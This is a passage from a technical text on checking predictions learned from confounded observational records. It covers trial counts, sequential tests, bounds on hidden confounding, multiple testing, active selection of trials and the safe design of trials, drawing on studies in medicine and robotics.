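After thirteen trials, the manager has enough evidence not to hand the service over expecting a 90% success rate, but still doesn't know what to do instead. The records give a 65% success rate for B, but that estimate may also be wrong, because it relies on the same operators and lacks the same column as the failed prediction for A.

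To compare two actions directly, the tester has to estimate both rates, and both estimates are noisy:

$$n \text{ per action} \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)}{\text{gap}^2}$$

With true rates of 60% and 70%, this comes to about 280 trials of each action, or 560 in total. That is 43 times the number needed to refute the prediction for A, mainly because B's real lead is a third as large as the error in A's predicted rate. A large error can be exposed in few trials, but finding the better action takes many whenever the two rates are close, although choosing the worse action then does less harm per case.

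A tester can test the predicted *difference* instead of the predicted level. *Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies* (2023) gives a reason to do so: an unrecorded difference in baseline risk can shift the outcomes of both treatments without changing the difference between them. A failed prediction about the level would then be a false alarm for anyone choosing between the treatments. In the running example, A leads by 24.6 points in the records, and about 20 trials of each action would usually refute a lead that large. The tester would then know that the records exaggerate A's advantage, but would still need the 280 trials of each action to show that B is ahead.

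### Rare failures

An event that happens in one case in 1,000 has a probability of $0.999^n$ of not appearing in $n$ trials. This probability falls to 5% only at about 3,000 trials. If a tester sees no failures in $n$ trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. After 300 trials without a failure, for example, it could still be 1%. This *rule of three* follows from setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05, which gives $p \approx \ln(20)/n$, and $\ln(20)$ is about 3. The rule slightly overstates the limit for small samples. After 13 trials without a failure, it gives 23%, while the exact limit is 21%.

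Even large relative errors take many trials to expose when the event is rare. Suppose a model learned from records predicts that an action causes a serious accident once in 10,000 cases, and the true rate is once in 1,000. The model is wrong by a factor of ten, but the gap is only 0.09 percentage points. A tester who rejects the prediction after two or more accidents needs about 3,000 trials for 80% power, and should expect about three accidents during those trials.

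### Why passing a test proves less than failing it

Suppose A succeeds in 12 of the 13 trials. This is consistent with the prediction of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for A's true rate runs from 64% to 99.8%, so A could still be worse than B. The test also often misses moderate errors, since an action with a true rate of 85% would pass it 88% of the time.

To certify the prediction, a tester has to reject the claim that A's success rate is below some tolerable level. If A's true success rate is 90%, showing that it is above 85% takes about 280 trials, and showing that it is above 88% takes about 1,500. These numbers apply to one action averaged over one population, but a model makes predictions for many actions in many situations.

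Certifying all of a model's estimates may be impossible in principle. *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) considers treatment effects that vary with recorded characteristics on a continuous scale, such as a patient's age. A tester would like to show that the correction function, which is the true effect at each value minus the effect estimated from the records, stays within stated limits everywhere. The paper proves that any test with at most a 5% chance of certifying a bad estimate also has at most a 5% chance of certifying a good one, which is no better than ignoring the trials and certifying at random 5% of the time.

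The proof starts from a world in which the correction stays within the limits and adds a spike, a very narrow range of cases in which the estimate is badly wrong. If the spike covers one case in 100,000, then 280 trials have a 0.3% chance of landing in it. The worlds with and without the spike produce almost identical data, so no test can reliably tell them apart, and the spike can be made as narrow as one likes. A wrong model can still be refuted if it is wrong in at least one region large enough for the trials to find.

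The theorem doesn't apply if we assume the correction is smooth. If the correction can't change much between patients aged 60 and 61, trials on one age provide information about the other. Fawkes and colleagues use a *Gaussian process*, a probability model for smooth functions, to derive intervals that contain the true effect with high probability, even for kinds of cases outside the trial. Those intervals depend on the assumed smoothness. Certification is also possible without this assumption when there are only a few known kinds of cases and each outcome is a success or a failure, but then the tester needs about 280 trials for each kind.

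The theorem has a counterpart for hidden confounding. Without further assumptions, a trial can give a lower bound on the strength of the confounding but not an upper bound.

### Putting a lower bound on confounding

In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) quantify the part of that question that can be answered. Their measure of confounding, $\Gamma$, compares the odds of treatment given only the recorded facts with the odds given everything that influenced the choice. $\Gamma$ is the largest factor by which the two differ in either direction, so a value of 1 means that nothing hidden affected the choice. In the running example, the odds of getting A were 0.54 overall, 1.86 in easy cases and 0.053 in hard ones. The odds in hard cases differ most from the overall odds, so $\Gamma$ is 0.54/0.053, or about 10.2.

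If somebody knew $\Gamma$, the records would confine the true average effect to an interval, which gets wider as $\Gamma$ grows. The method uses this in reverse:

1. Estimate the average effect from the randomised trial.
2. Assume $\Gamma$ = 1 and compute the interval that the records allow.
3. If the trial's estimate lies outside the interval by more than sampling error can explain, reject that value of $\Gamma$ and try a slightly larger one.
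4. Stop at the first value that the trial does not reject.

The lower bound is the value at which the search stops. If the assumptions hold and the samples are large, it exceeds the true strength at most 5% of the time.

The same reasoning works for A's success rate alone. At $\Gamma$ = 1, the records are consistent only with a rate of 90%, and each further unit of $\Gamma$ lowers the smallest possible rate by 6.5 points, up to $\Gamma$ = 9. If A succeeds in 8 of 13 trials, its true rate is at most 83% at one-sided 95% confidence, so $\Gamma$ must be at least about 2. With 168 successes in 280 trials, the upper limit on the true rate is 65%, and the lower bound on $\Gamma$ rises to about 4.9. Even an endless trial would raise that bound only to 5.6, well short of 10.2. This gap arises because the method has to allow for the most damaging hidden factor of each strength, which would track success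 as closely as possible, while difficulty predicts success only loosely. De Bartolomeis and colleagues likewise found that their bound got tighter as the hidden factor became more closely correlated with the outcome.

The test was checked on datasets in which the true strength of confounding had been set to 5. One came from a randomised experiment on how marketing e-mails affected customers' spending over the next two weeks. Part of it served as the trial. The rest was turned into confounded "records" by dropping cases selectively and hiding the variable that guided the selection. The smaller version had 2,300 customers in the trial and 6,150 in the records, and the larger had 7,680 and 20,500. The test did not reject strengths above 5 in either version. It was much better at rejecting strengths below 5 in the larger version, but it still had little power against values just under 5.

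De Bartolomeis and colleagues applied their method to the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone replacement therapy with both a randomised trial and an observational study. The observational data suggested that the therapy protected women against heart disease and stroke, but the trial indicated the opposite. They compared their lower bound with a *critical value*, the smallest $\Gamma$ at which the observational data would be compatible with no effect. If the lower bound exceeds the critical value, the confounding is strong enough to undermine the conclusion drawn from the observational data.

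| Outcome | Women included in the records | Critical value | Lower bound from the trial | Records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | No earlier use of the therapy | 1.017 | 1.052 | Yes |
| Stroke | Up to 20 years of use | 1.172 | 1.207 | Yes |
| Coronary heart disease | No earlier use of the therapy | 1.017 | 1.009 | No |
| Coronary heart disease | Up to 20 years of use | 1.164 | 1.224 | Yes |

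A cruder test for any confounding would have flagged all four rows. The method's more selective result for heart disease agrees with later research, which traced much of the original contradiction to how long the women had already been on the therapy. But this is only modest support for the method, because the margins are small, from 0.008 to 0.06, and the critical values are estimates. In the running example, the margin could be much larger. The critical value for A's lead over B is about 3.5, and about 40 trials of A with 60% successes would put the lower bound above it.

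The method assumes that treatment effects are the same in the trial and in the records for people with the same recorded characteristics. If they aren't, it will report the difference as confounding. It can also miss confounding that biases the estimates in opposite directions for different people and cancels out on average, and it can't detect confounding among the kinds of people the trial left out.

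A failed comparison doesn't show what caused the error either. Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, try to infer the cause from where the error is largest. If a hidden factor influenced the choice of treatment, that choice should be hardest to predict for the kinds of patients whose estimates are most biased. If the error comes from who ended up in the dataset, inclusion should be hard to predict for those patients instead. This diagnosis requires an estimate of the bias for each kind of patient, so it needs a much larger trial than detecting an average bias does.

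### Reading the results after every trial

A tester who has planned 13 trials can stop at the fourth failure, because the remaining trials can't change the verdict. But the tester can't repeat a fixed-size test after each trial and stop at the first rejection, because the chance of a false alarm builds up. If A really succeeds in 90% of cases and the tester applies an exact test at the 5% level after every trial, that chance reaches about 9% by the 20th trial and keeps growing. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem from running a standard fixed-size test repeatedly on simulated comparisons of robot policies.

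*Sequential tests* account for repeated looks at the data. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. To test the 90% prediction for A against an alternative of 60%, the procedure starts with an evidence score of 1. Each success multiplies the score by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4/0.1, or 4. The test stops and rejects the prediction when the score reaches 20, which is $1/\alpha$.

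The threshold works because, if the prediction is right, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1. The score then behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one coin, plays a fair game and can't go into debt. It has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs and however often the tester checks. This is Ville's inequality. Statisticians call a non-negative score an *e-value* if its average is at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true, and an *e-process* if that holds whenever the tester chooses to stop.

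If A really succeeds in 60% of cases, this test takes about 12 trials on average. Roughly a third of runs end within five trials, since three failures by then are enough to reject the prediction. But by the 13th trial, this test has rejected the prediction in only 71% of runs, compared with 83% for the fixed test. The tester gives up some power at any given number of trials in exchange for being able to stop early or carry on.

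The multipliers above also suit only one alternative. If A's true rate is 85%, the evidence score shrinks over a typical run, and the test will probably never reject the false prediction. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, deal with this problem by adjusting the bet as results come in. Their method, N-SCORE, compares two robot policies that earn scores between 0 and 1. In each round it runs both policies once and multiplies the evidence by

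$$1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

where $r_1$ is the new policy's score, $r_0$ is the old policy's score and $\xi$ is a stake between 0 and 1. With a stake of 0.5, a round in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the evidence by 1.5, a round in which only the old one succeeds halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The method can choose each stake from all the earlier results, as long as it does so before it sees the next one.

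An open-ended test that can detect gaps of any size needs extra trials when the gap is small. Agrawal and colleagues show that as the gap shrinks towards zero, the number of trials must grow slightly faster than the usual formula implies, by a factor of order $\ln\ln(1/D_{\mathrm{KL}})$. This factor grows so slowly that it matters much less in practice than the squared gap.

### What sequential tests have saved in robotics

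Robot experiments are slow, because somebody has to reset the scene after every attempt, and researchers often compare policies on only 10 to 60 trials. The 2025 work by Snyder and colleagues introduced a test called STEP, which computes the best stopping rule for success-or-failure results under a fixed maximum number of trials. They applied it and two earlier sequential tests to real robots at a 5% error rate. The formula for comparing two actions predicts their results reasonably well:

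| Task | Success rates observed over all trials | Trials per policy or condition from the formula | Trials per policy or condition in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | about 8 | 7 to 14 |
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | about 15 | 17 to 23 |
| Carrot on a plate, two amounts of clutter | 59% and 68% | about 350 | undecided after 100 |
| Carrot on a plate, two policies | 68% and 76% | about 390 | undecided after 100 |

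Snyder and colleagues calculate that a reliable verdict on the last two comparisons would need a budget of about 500 trials on each side, roughly ten times what is usual in the field. An 8-point lead in 100 trials is weak evidence.

STEP saved many trials when the planned maximum was high. In three simulated tasks, each with a limit of 500 trials per policy, it reached a decision after 36, 131 and 225 trials. The total of 392 was about 30% lower than the two earlier sequential tests required. The slowest task compared success rates of 0% and 3%. Despite this small gap, it took far fewer trials than the carrot comparisons would have needed, because outcomes hardly vary when nearly every attempt fails.

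The 2026 work measured how many trials a finer score saves. Earlier researchers had run five tasks on real robots, with 50 trials per policy and task, or 500 in all. In a replay of those results, STEP needed 376 trials using only success or failure, and N-SCORE needed 286 using partial credit for completed subtasks. In simulation, the total fell from 2,000 trials to 1,280 with STEP and 598 with N-SCORE. Most of the saving from STEP to N-SCORE comes from the scores themselves, since an older general-purpose method needed only 260 trials on the real robots with the same partial credit. Partial credit also slightly changes what is being compared, because a policy can make more progress on average and still finish the task less often.

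All these counts assume that the trials are independent and come from the same population as the later cases. But results from the same machine, ward or customer tend to resemble each other. If a tester runs ten trials at each site and outcomes at the same site have a correlation of 0.1, those ten give only about as much information as five independent trials.

### Testing many situations at once

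A world model makes predictions for many situations, and the tester rarely knows which predictions are wrong. Suppose the tester checks 100 predictions of 90% success, with 13 trials for each. Even if every prediction is correct, the four-failure rule will reject about three, and the probability that it will reject at least one is 97%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each of the 100 tests then gets a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. To catch a true success rate of 60% with 80% power, the tester needs 30 trials per situation and rejects on ten or more failures. The total rises from 13 trials to 3,000. Most of that increase comes from testing 100 situations. The stricter threshold adds much less because the trials needed per situation grow only with the logarithm of the number of tests.

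Spreading a few trials across all the situations and testing the average failure rate works if the model is wrong nearly everywhere. If it is wrong in only one situation out of 100, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.3%, and the tester would need more than 60,000 trials to detect the change. A tester who knew which situation to test could detect the same error in 13 trials.

Dividing the permitted error rate more efficiently can reduce the number of trials needed to compare several policies. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks robot policies by testing them in pairs, and seven policies make 21 pairs. The method gives each comparison a share of the permitted error rate. When it settles one comparison, it passes that share on to the undecided ones. It also directs further trials towards the policies in the undecided comparisons. On one set of real-robot results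 with four policies, the method cut the number of trials by about half compared with a Bonferroni correction. The savings on synthetic data were smaller, from under 1% to 37%.

Badithela and colleagues also used a world model's predictions to help decide how the method first divides the permitted error rate. In one experiment, the world model's scores for six policies had a correlation of only 0.05 with their real performance. The guarantee against false rankings still held, and the method needed about as many trials as it did without a world model. In another experiment, the correlation was 0.89, but the world model only reduced the number of trials from 204 to 195. A model learned from old data can therefore help plan the trials without compromising the validity of their results, though it may help only a little.

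### Targeted trials and background randomisation

Instead of planning trials, a designer can let the system act at random now and then and collect the results. This requires little planning but a great deal of time. Suppose a system chooses at random in 1% of its steps, with ten actions to choose from, and a particular situation comes up in 1% of steps. A given action then gets a random trial in that situation once in 100,000 steps:

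$$0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{10} \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

With background randomisation, 13 trials take about 1.3 million steps on average, and the designer should allow about 1.9 million to be 95% sure of getting them. If the system instead tried the action every time the situation came up, 13 trials would take about 1,300 steps. Comparing A and B requires 280 trials of each action, which would take about 28 million steps with background randomisation.

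This calculation applies to actions the system would not otherwise take. If the policy already uses an action in every case, as the greedy agent does with A, ordinary operation exposes the error within a dozen or so cases. Background randomisation is most useful for finding errors nobody suspected, since it eventually covers every action in every situation that occurs. Targeted trials are about a thousand times faster in this example, but only for the action and situation the tester chose.

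## Choosing which actions to try

Once a tester suspects that the prediction for A is wrong, refuting it takes 13 trials. But a model makes predictions for many actions in many situations, and the tester can check only a few of them. Testers usually try the actions on which the models in an ensemble disagree most. This can work well when the models are wrong because they lack data, but it directs trials away from errors that all the models share.

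### Trying the actions on which the models disagree

*Active learning* is a branch of machine learning in which a program picks which examples people label. One long-standing method, query by committee, trains several models on the labels collected so far and collects new labels where the models' predictions differ most. Any new label there will contradict some of the models, so it should improve them more than a label they all predicted.

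In the running example, the resampled models' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.80 points for A and 0.93 for B, so a tester who follows this rule starts with B. If the tester adds each result to the old records and retrains, the models continue to disagree more about B than about A for about 860 trials, and A gets its first trial only after that. By then the estimate for B has risen from 65.4% to about 66.5%, the estimate for A is still 90%, and the policy still chooses A. If the service also had some actions with only 20 records each, the tester would try those first, because small samples produce the widest spread. In Afrin and Shihab's terms, the rule reduces the errors specific to each model but does not account for the error they share.

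The rule can fail even when nothing has distorted the data. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested it on reward models that judge summaries. They fine-tuned every ensemble member from the same pretrained 417-million-parameter language model. The members differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and in the examples they were trained on. At each step, the program drew 16 random pairs of summaries, chose one pair, and got the label showing which summary people had preferred, until it had 4,096 labels.

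Gleave and Irving compared three ways of choosing pairs: taking the pair on which the ensemble members' predictions varied most, picking a member at random and following its highest predicted reward, and taking the pair about which a single model was least certain. None produced a significantly more accurate reward model than choosing pairs at random.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth so they could measure each ensemble's errors exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for no more than about 13% of the variation in error. They suspect the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that a similar rule saved labels in about three-quarters of their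 simulated robot tasks and Atari games, where a shared starting point is less of a problem. Gleave and Irving tested only one narrow task, and they note that choosing from a fixed pool of summaries may understate what active learning can do.

Later results are mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a related rule on four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The rule uses no ensemble. It selects prompts by how uncertain the language model is about its answer, then selects pairs of answers by the gap between their implied scores. It had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B, by largely preventing the collapses that occurred in some training runs under random selection.

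*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between networks to choose which answers to label. Its reward model has 100 small networks on top of a common base. Each network includes a random component that training never changes, which keeps their predictions different where data are scarce. For every prompt, the system generates 16 answers and requests a label for the pair on which the 100 networks differ most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a conventional method that used 200,000.

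Part of that tenfold saving came from updating the models as labels arrived, which the conventional method didn't do. The labels came from a simulator built on a larger language model, not from people. The paper's headline figure of a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation.

Two other 2026 papers also support active selection. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent improvements over earlier selection methods.

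Disagreement can thus save many labels. It probably saves the most when the designers keep the members different and the system can generate new options to compare. But in all of these experiments the models lacked data, and each new label was a fair sample of the judgement they were supposed to learn. None of the experiments tested whether disagreement finds errors that a hidden confounder has introduced into the old records. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a related problem in three robot tasks, where reward models learned the wrong causes of people's preferences even after large numbers of comparisons. Every way of collecting the comparisons was prone to this problem.

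### Trying the actions with the most room for error

An alternative is to ask how far each recorded rate could be from the truth. The section on agreement among models found these limits for A and B by counting all the cases that got the other action first as failures and then as successes. In general, if $s$ is the share of cases that got an action and $r$ is the success rate among them, then

$$s\,r \;\le\; P(\text{success}\mid do(a)) \;\le\; s\,r + (1-s)$$

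The economist Charles Manski published a general version of these bounds in 1990. In the running example, the ranges compare with the spread of the ensemble's predictions as follows:

| Action | Share of cases that got it | Recorded success rate | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate | Width of the range | Spread of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 90% | 31.5% | 96.5% | 65 points | 0.80 points |
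| B | 65% | about 65% | 42.5% | 77.5% | 35 points | 0.93 points |

The width is $1-s$, so it depends only on how often the operators used the action. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't change it. The two measures rank the actions in opposite orders.

The range for B lies entirely inside the range for A, so the records don't show which action is better. A's true lead over B could be anything from −46 to +54 points. When every case gets one of two actions, the widths of the two ranges add up to 100 points, and the range of possible differences always includes zero. No recorded lead, however large, can establish which action is better without a further assumption.

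The ranges also show that A is the better action to try first. If the manager has to choose now, always using A could do up to 46 points worse than using B, and always using B could do up to 54 points worse than using A. If trials reveal A's true rate, B's rate still lies between 42.5% and 77.5%, so the manager can use A if its rate is above the midpoint of 60%, and B otherwise. This limits the possible loss to 17.5 points, half the width of B's range. Learning B's rate first would leave a possible loss of up to 32.5 points.

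Width alone would be a poor guide in a service with many actions, though. If operators used an action in 1% of cases and it succeeded in 10% of those, its range runs from 0.1% to 99.1%. By this measure, every rarely used action looks promising, even if operators avoided it for good reasons. A tester also has to consider how many cases the decision affects, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether the extreme values are plausible.

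A tester can exclude implausible values by assuming a limit on $\Gamma$, the measure of hidden confounding from the previous section. If $\Gamma$ is at most 2, A's true rate lies between 83.5% and about 93%, and B's between about 54% and 71%. B now has the wider range, but the ranges no longer overlap, so the tester would conclude that A is better without a trial. The true $\Gamma$ in the example is about 10, and A's true rate is 60%. Assuming too low a limit can therefore lead the tester to skip the trial that would have exposed the error. The ranges begin to overlap at a $\Gamma$ of about 3.5, so a tester who can't exclude confounding that strong should try A.

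### Refuting predictions from the records alone

A prediction that falls outside even the worst-case range doesn't need a trial. Suppose a model predicted that A would succeed in 98% of cases. The records contain 140 failures of A among 4,000 cases, so A must fail in at least 3.5% of all cases, even if it would have succeeded in all the others. Sampling error shifts that limit by only about half a percentage point, so the records refute the prediction. A prediction of 90% is inside the range, so only a trial can refute it.

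In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for *digital twins*, simulators that predict how a real process will respond to interventions. They call a twin correct if its simulated outcomes have the same distribution as the real ones under every possible sequence of actions. If there is any chance that the people in the records departed from a sequence, even unlimited records don't determine what that sequence would have produced, so the records alone can't certify the twin. Extra assumptions can make certification possible, such as that the actions were chosen at random or that the recorded state and the action fully determine what happens next.

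To refute the twin, a tester only needs to find something that must be true if the twin is correct and show that it is false. The worst-case ranges provide such tests, but they become very wide for long sequences of actions. If the doctors gave a particular dose in 35% of cases at each of four steps, independently of the earlier doses, only 1.5% of patients would have received it all four times. The range for the outcome of that sequence would cover 98.5% of the possible values.

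Cornish and colleagues narrow the range by looking at patients whose condition develops in a particular way. If a doctor departed from the sequence at the second step, nobody knows how the patient's condition would have developed under the full sequence. They therefore check each patient's condition only up to the point of departure. If it fits the chosen pattern until then, they keep the patient in the calculation and assign the worst possible outcome.

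Suppose 1,000 patients start in similar condition and 900 of them get a first dose. Of these, 500 then have low blood pressure, and 450 of the 500 get a second dose. Only 20 of the other 400 get a second dose. In total, 470 of the 1,000 patients followed the two-dose sequence, so the range covers 53% of the possible values. For patients with low blood pressure after the first dose, the calculation includes those 500 and the 100 who never got a first dose. Of these 600, 450 followed the sequence, so the range covers 25%. Cornish and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow these ranges without further assumptions.

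They tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, against intensive-care records of 11,677 patients with sepsis. The tests covered the first four hours of each stay and 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. They used 5% of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses about 14 physiological quantities and the rest to test them, with a correction for multiple testing. The records refuted the simulator on 10 of the 14 quantities. These four had the most rejections:

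| Quantity | Hypotheses rejected with the new bounds | Hypotheses rejected with Manski's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium in the blood | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium in the blood | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |

Pulse consistently simulated chloride levels and skin temperatures that were too low and sodium and glucose levels that were too high, which gives its developers a place to start. Comparing its output directly with the records would have been misleading. For blood bicarbonate, the tests refuted the simulator in one situation where its average was close to the recorded average, but not in another where the averages were further apart.

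These tests are cautious, and a prediction that passes may still be badly wrong. The case study used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives bounds that are valid for any sample size but wide. With 4,000 records, they would be too wide to refute even the 98% prediction for A. The inequality also requires a lowest and highest value for each outcome, so Cornish and colleagues replaced extreme measurements with the 20th or 80th percentile. They chose the groups of patients by an improvised procedure, and the results apply only if patients respond to treatment as they did when the records were made. Still, these checks use no real trials, so it makes sense to run them first and save the trials for predictions that pass.

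### Dividing trials between groups

Once a tester has chosen the actions, old records can also help to decide how many trials each should get. Rosenman and Owen (2021), in *Designing Experiments Informed by Observational Studies*, consider a trial that compares a treatment with a control in several groups of patients. The estimates are most precise overall if the number of trials of action $a$ in group $k$ is proportional to

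$$\sqrt{w_k}\;\sigma_{k,a}$$

where $w_k$ is the group's weight and $\sigma_{k,a}$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. Actions with more variable outcomes get more trials. The snag is that nobody knows $\sigma_{k,a}$ before the trial, and confounding can distort an estimate from the records.

In the running example, the recorded rates of 90% for A and 65% for B imply standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.48, so this formula would assign 217 of 560 trials to A and 343 to B. But A's true rate is 60%, so its outcomes are slightly more variable than B's. With this split, the variance of the estimated difference between the actions would be 7% larger than with 280 trials of each.

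Rosenman and Owen guard against this by assuming a limit on $\Gamma$. For success-or-failure outcomes, this limit gives a range of possible success rates, and therefore a range of possible standard deviations. They then choose the division of trials whose worst result, relative to a default such as an equal split, is best. In the example, if the tester allows for the actual confounding, both actions could have a true success rate of 50%. Their outcomes would then be equally variable, and the method would assign 280 trials to each.

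They tested the method by drawing simulated 1,000-woman experiments from the Women's Health Initiative trial data. Compared with an equal split, the average squared error fell by up to 5.6% when they grouped women by age and history of cardiovascular disease. It didn't fall when they grouped women only by the amount of sunlight at their clinic, which was unrelated to heart disease. The gains are small, but the records affect only the sizes of the groups, so confounding in the records can make the trial less efficient but doesn't bias its result. The method assumes that women in the same group have the same average outcomes and variability in the trial as in the records, and it requires someone to choose the limit on $\Gamma$.

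This design reduces the noise in the trial's estimates but doesn't target the recorded rates most likely to be wrong. *Learning What to Learn* (2025) divides a sample between experiments whose results the analyst will later combine with observational estimates. The division accounts for both the variance of the final answer and its sensitivity to bias.

### Trials that separate rival explanations

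Disagreement is a much better guide when the models represent different explanations of the records. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies programs that learn to copy an expert. In its main example, a program learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the program can learn to brake when the light is on. It then predicts the recorded driving well but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the program itself brakes.

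Testing on held-out records doesn't reveal this mistake. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving simulator experiment in which one program received the car's recent path as well as the current view. It predicted held-out driving better than a program without the recent path, but when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Their remedy starts with a list of possible causes of the expert's actions, such as the brake light and a pedestrian. With $n$ candidates there are $2^n$ combinations, and a single network learns a policy for each combination by training with different inputs switched off. The tester can then proceed in either of two ways:

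- **Asking the expert:** The program collects situations by driving with a mixture of the policies, finds those where the policies disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there.
- **Running the policies:** The program tries different policies in the environment and compares their total rewards. It fits one weight per candidate cause, so ten candidates require ten weights, although there are 1,024 combinations.

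In the driving example, a pedestrian in the road with the brake light off is an informative situation, because a policy based on the light keeps going while one based on the pedestrian brakes. The members of an ordinary ensemble might never disagree there, because they could all have learned to rely on the light.

de Haan and colleagues report that their approach needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the program encounters. It assumes that the observations divide into separate factors, that the true causes are among them, and that either an expert or a reward is available. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) avoids asking the expert or using rewards. It varies the starting state of the system to find the observations that the program should ignore, and was effective in two simulated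 control tasks.

The same reasoning applies to A and B. One explanation of the records is that the operators chose actions at random, and another is that they sent easy cases to A. For new trials on randomly assigned cases, the first explanation predicts a 90% success rate for A and the second predicts 60%. For B, they predict 65% and 70%. Thirteen trials of A will usually show that the first explanation is wrong, while B would take about 640. The best action to try is the one for which the explanations' predictions differ most, relative to the noise.

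With many factors, it can be unclear which cause which. Frederick Eberhardt and colleagues studied how many experiments are enough to identify the *causal graph*, the map of which factors cause which, and a counting argument shows why the number can be small. Suppose the records already show which pairs of factors are directly linked, but not in which direction. If an experimenter sets one factor of a linked pair at random and leaves the other alone, the two stay linked only if the randomised factor is the cause. Each pair therefore needs one experiment that randomises exactly one of its two factors.

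An experimenter can separate every pair of factors by giving each factor a different binary number and, in experiment $k$, randomising every factor whose $k$-th digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for each pair, some experiment randomises one factor and not the other. This takes $\log_2 N$ experiments for $N$ factors, rounded up, which is 3 for eight factors and 10 for 1,000. If the experimenter can randomise only one factor at a time, $N-1$ experiments are enough.

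This argument makes the strong assumptions that there are no hidden common causes, that there are no loops in which factors affect each other, and that the records show every direct link correctly. The experimenter must also be able to randomise several factors at once. Each experiment needs enough trials to detect a link reliably, so three experiments may mean hundreds of trials.

### Reserving some trials for random checks

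Every rule for choosing trials can miss errors. Testing where models disagree misses the errors they share, and relying on worst-case ranges can miss a small group of cases for which an action works badly. Comparing rival explanations fails if nobody thought of the right one. Picking some predictions at random gives every prediction a chance of being checked, including those nobody suspects are wrong.

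Random checks also give a fair estimate of how many of the model's predictions are wrong. A tester who checks only suspicious predictions will probably find a high proportion of errors, but can't infer from it how many of the other predictions are wrong.

Suppose the service can afford 720 trials, and that the model also makes many other predictions of success rates near 90%. One possible allocation is:

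| Purpose | Trials |
|---|---|
| A, in randomly assigned cases | 280 |
| B, in randomly assigned cases | 280 |
| Ten other predictions chosen by lot, with 13 trials each | 130 |
| Repeat checks of predictions that fail | 30 |

The first 13 trials of A test the 90% prediction, and the tester can reuse them in the comparison with B. If one in ten of the other predictions is as wrong as the one for A, the random checks have a 58% chance of catching at least one such error. If one in four is that wrong, the chance is 90%.

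The repeat checks are necessary because a correct prediction can fail a check by chance. Even if all ten predictions are correct, there is a 29% chance that at least one will fail its first check. A correct prediction has only about a 0.1% chance of failing twice. If all ten pass, the tester can't conclude that the model is reliable, because at 95% confidence, up to 31% of its predictions could be as wrong as the one for A.

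The random checks and repeats take up 22% of the budget. Adding those trials to the comparison of A and B would raise the chance of showing that B is better from 80% to 88%. The tester has to judge whether that gain is more useful than checking the other predictions, based on how much they trust the list of suspect predictions. If randomly chosen predictions turn out to be wrong about as often as the suspect ones, the targeting isn't working, and more of the next round's budget should go to random checks.

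## Keeping trial actions safe

Each of the 720 trials in that plan affects a real case, and some will fail because the tester chose a worse action than the operators would have. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that once a policy starts collecting its own data, it has to meet the same safety requirements as any system acting online. The tester therefore needs a limit on the harm the trials can do, and the limit shouldn't depend on the model under test.

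### Why the model can't set its own limits

Suppose the manager of the service lets the learned policy use only actions with a predicted success rate of at least 70%. The model predicts 90% for A and 65% for B, so the manager allows only A. The true rates are 60% for A and 70% for B, so only B should have been allowed.

Trials of A will soon expose the first mistake. The second can last indefinitely, like the error about action D in the earlier example, because the policy never uses B. The model's errors determine which of its predictions get tested, so an action it wrongly rates as dangerous stays untried and the error goes uncorrected.

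Making the model more cautious tends to make this worse. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) argues that the pessimism that keeps an offline policy safe also "severely paralyzes" its exploration. It proposes training a policy offline to collect data near the edge of what the existing data covers, and keeping that policy fixed while it acts. This is a sensible way to deal with thin data, but it wouldn't lead anyone to test A, which has 1,400 records and is far from that edge.

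### Starting from a known default

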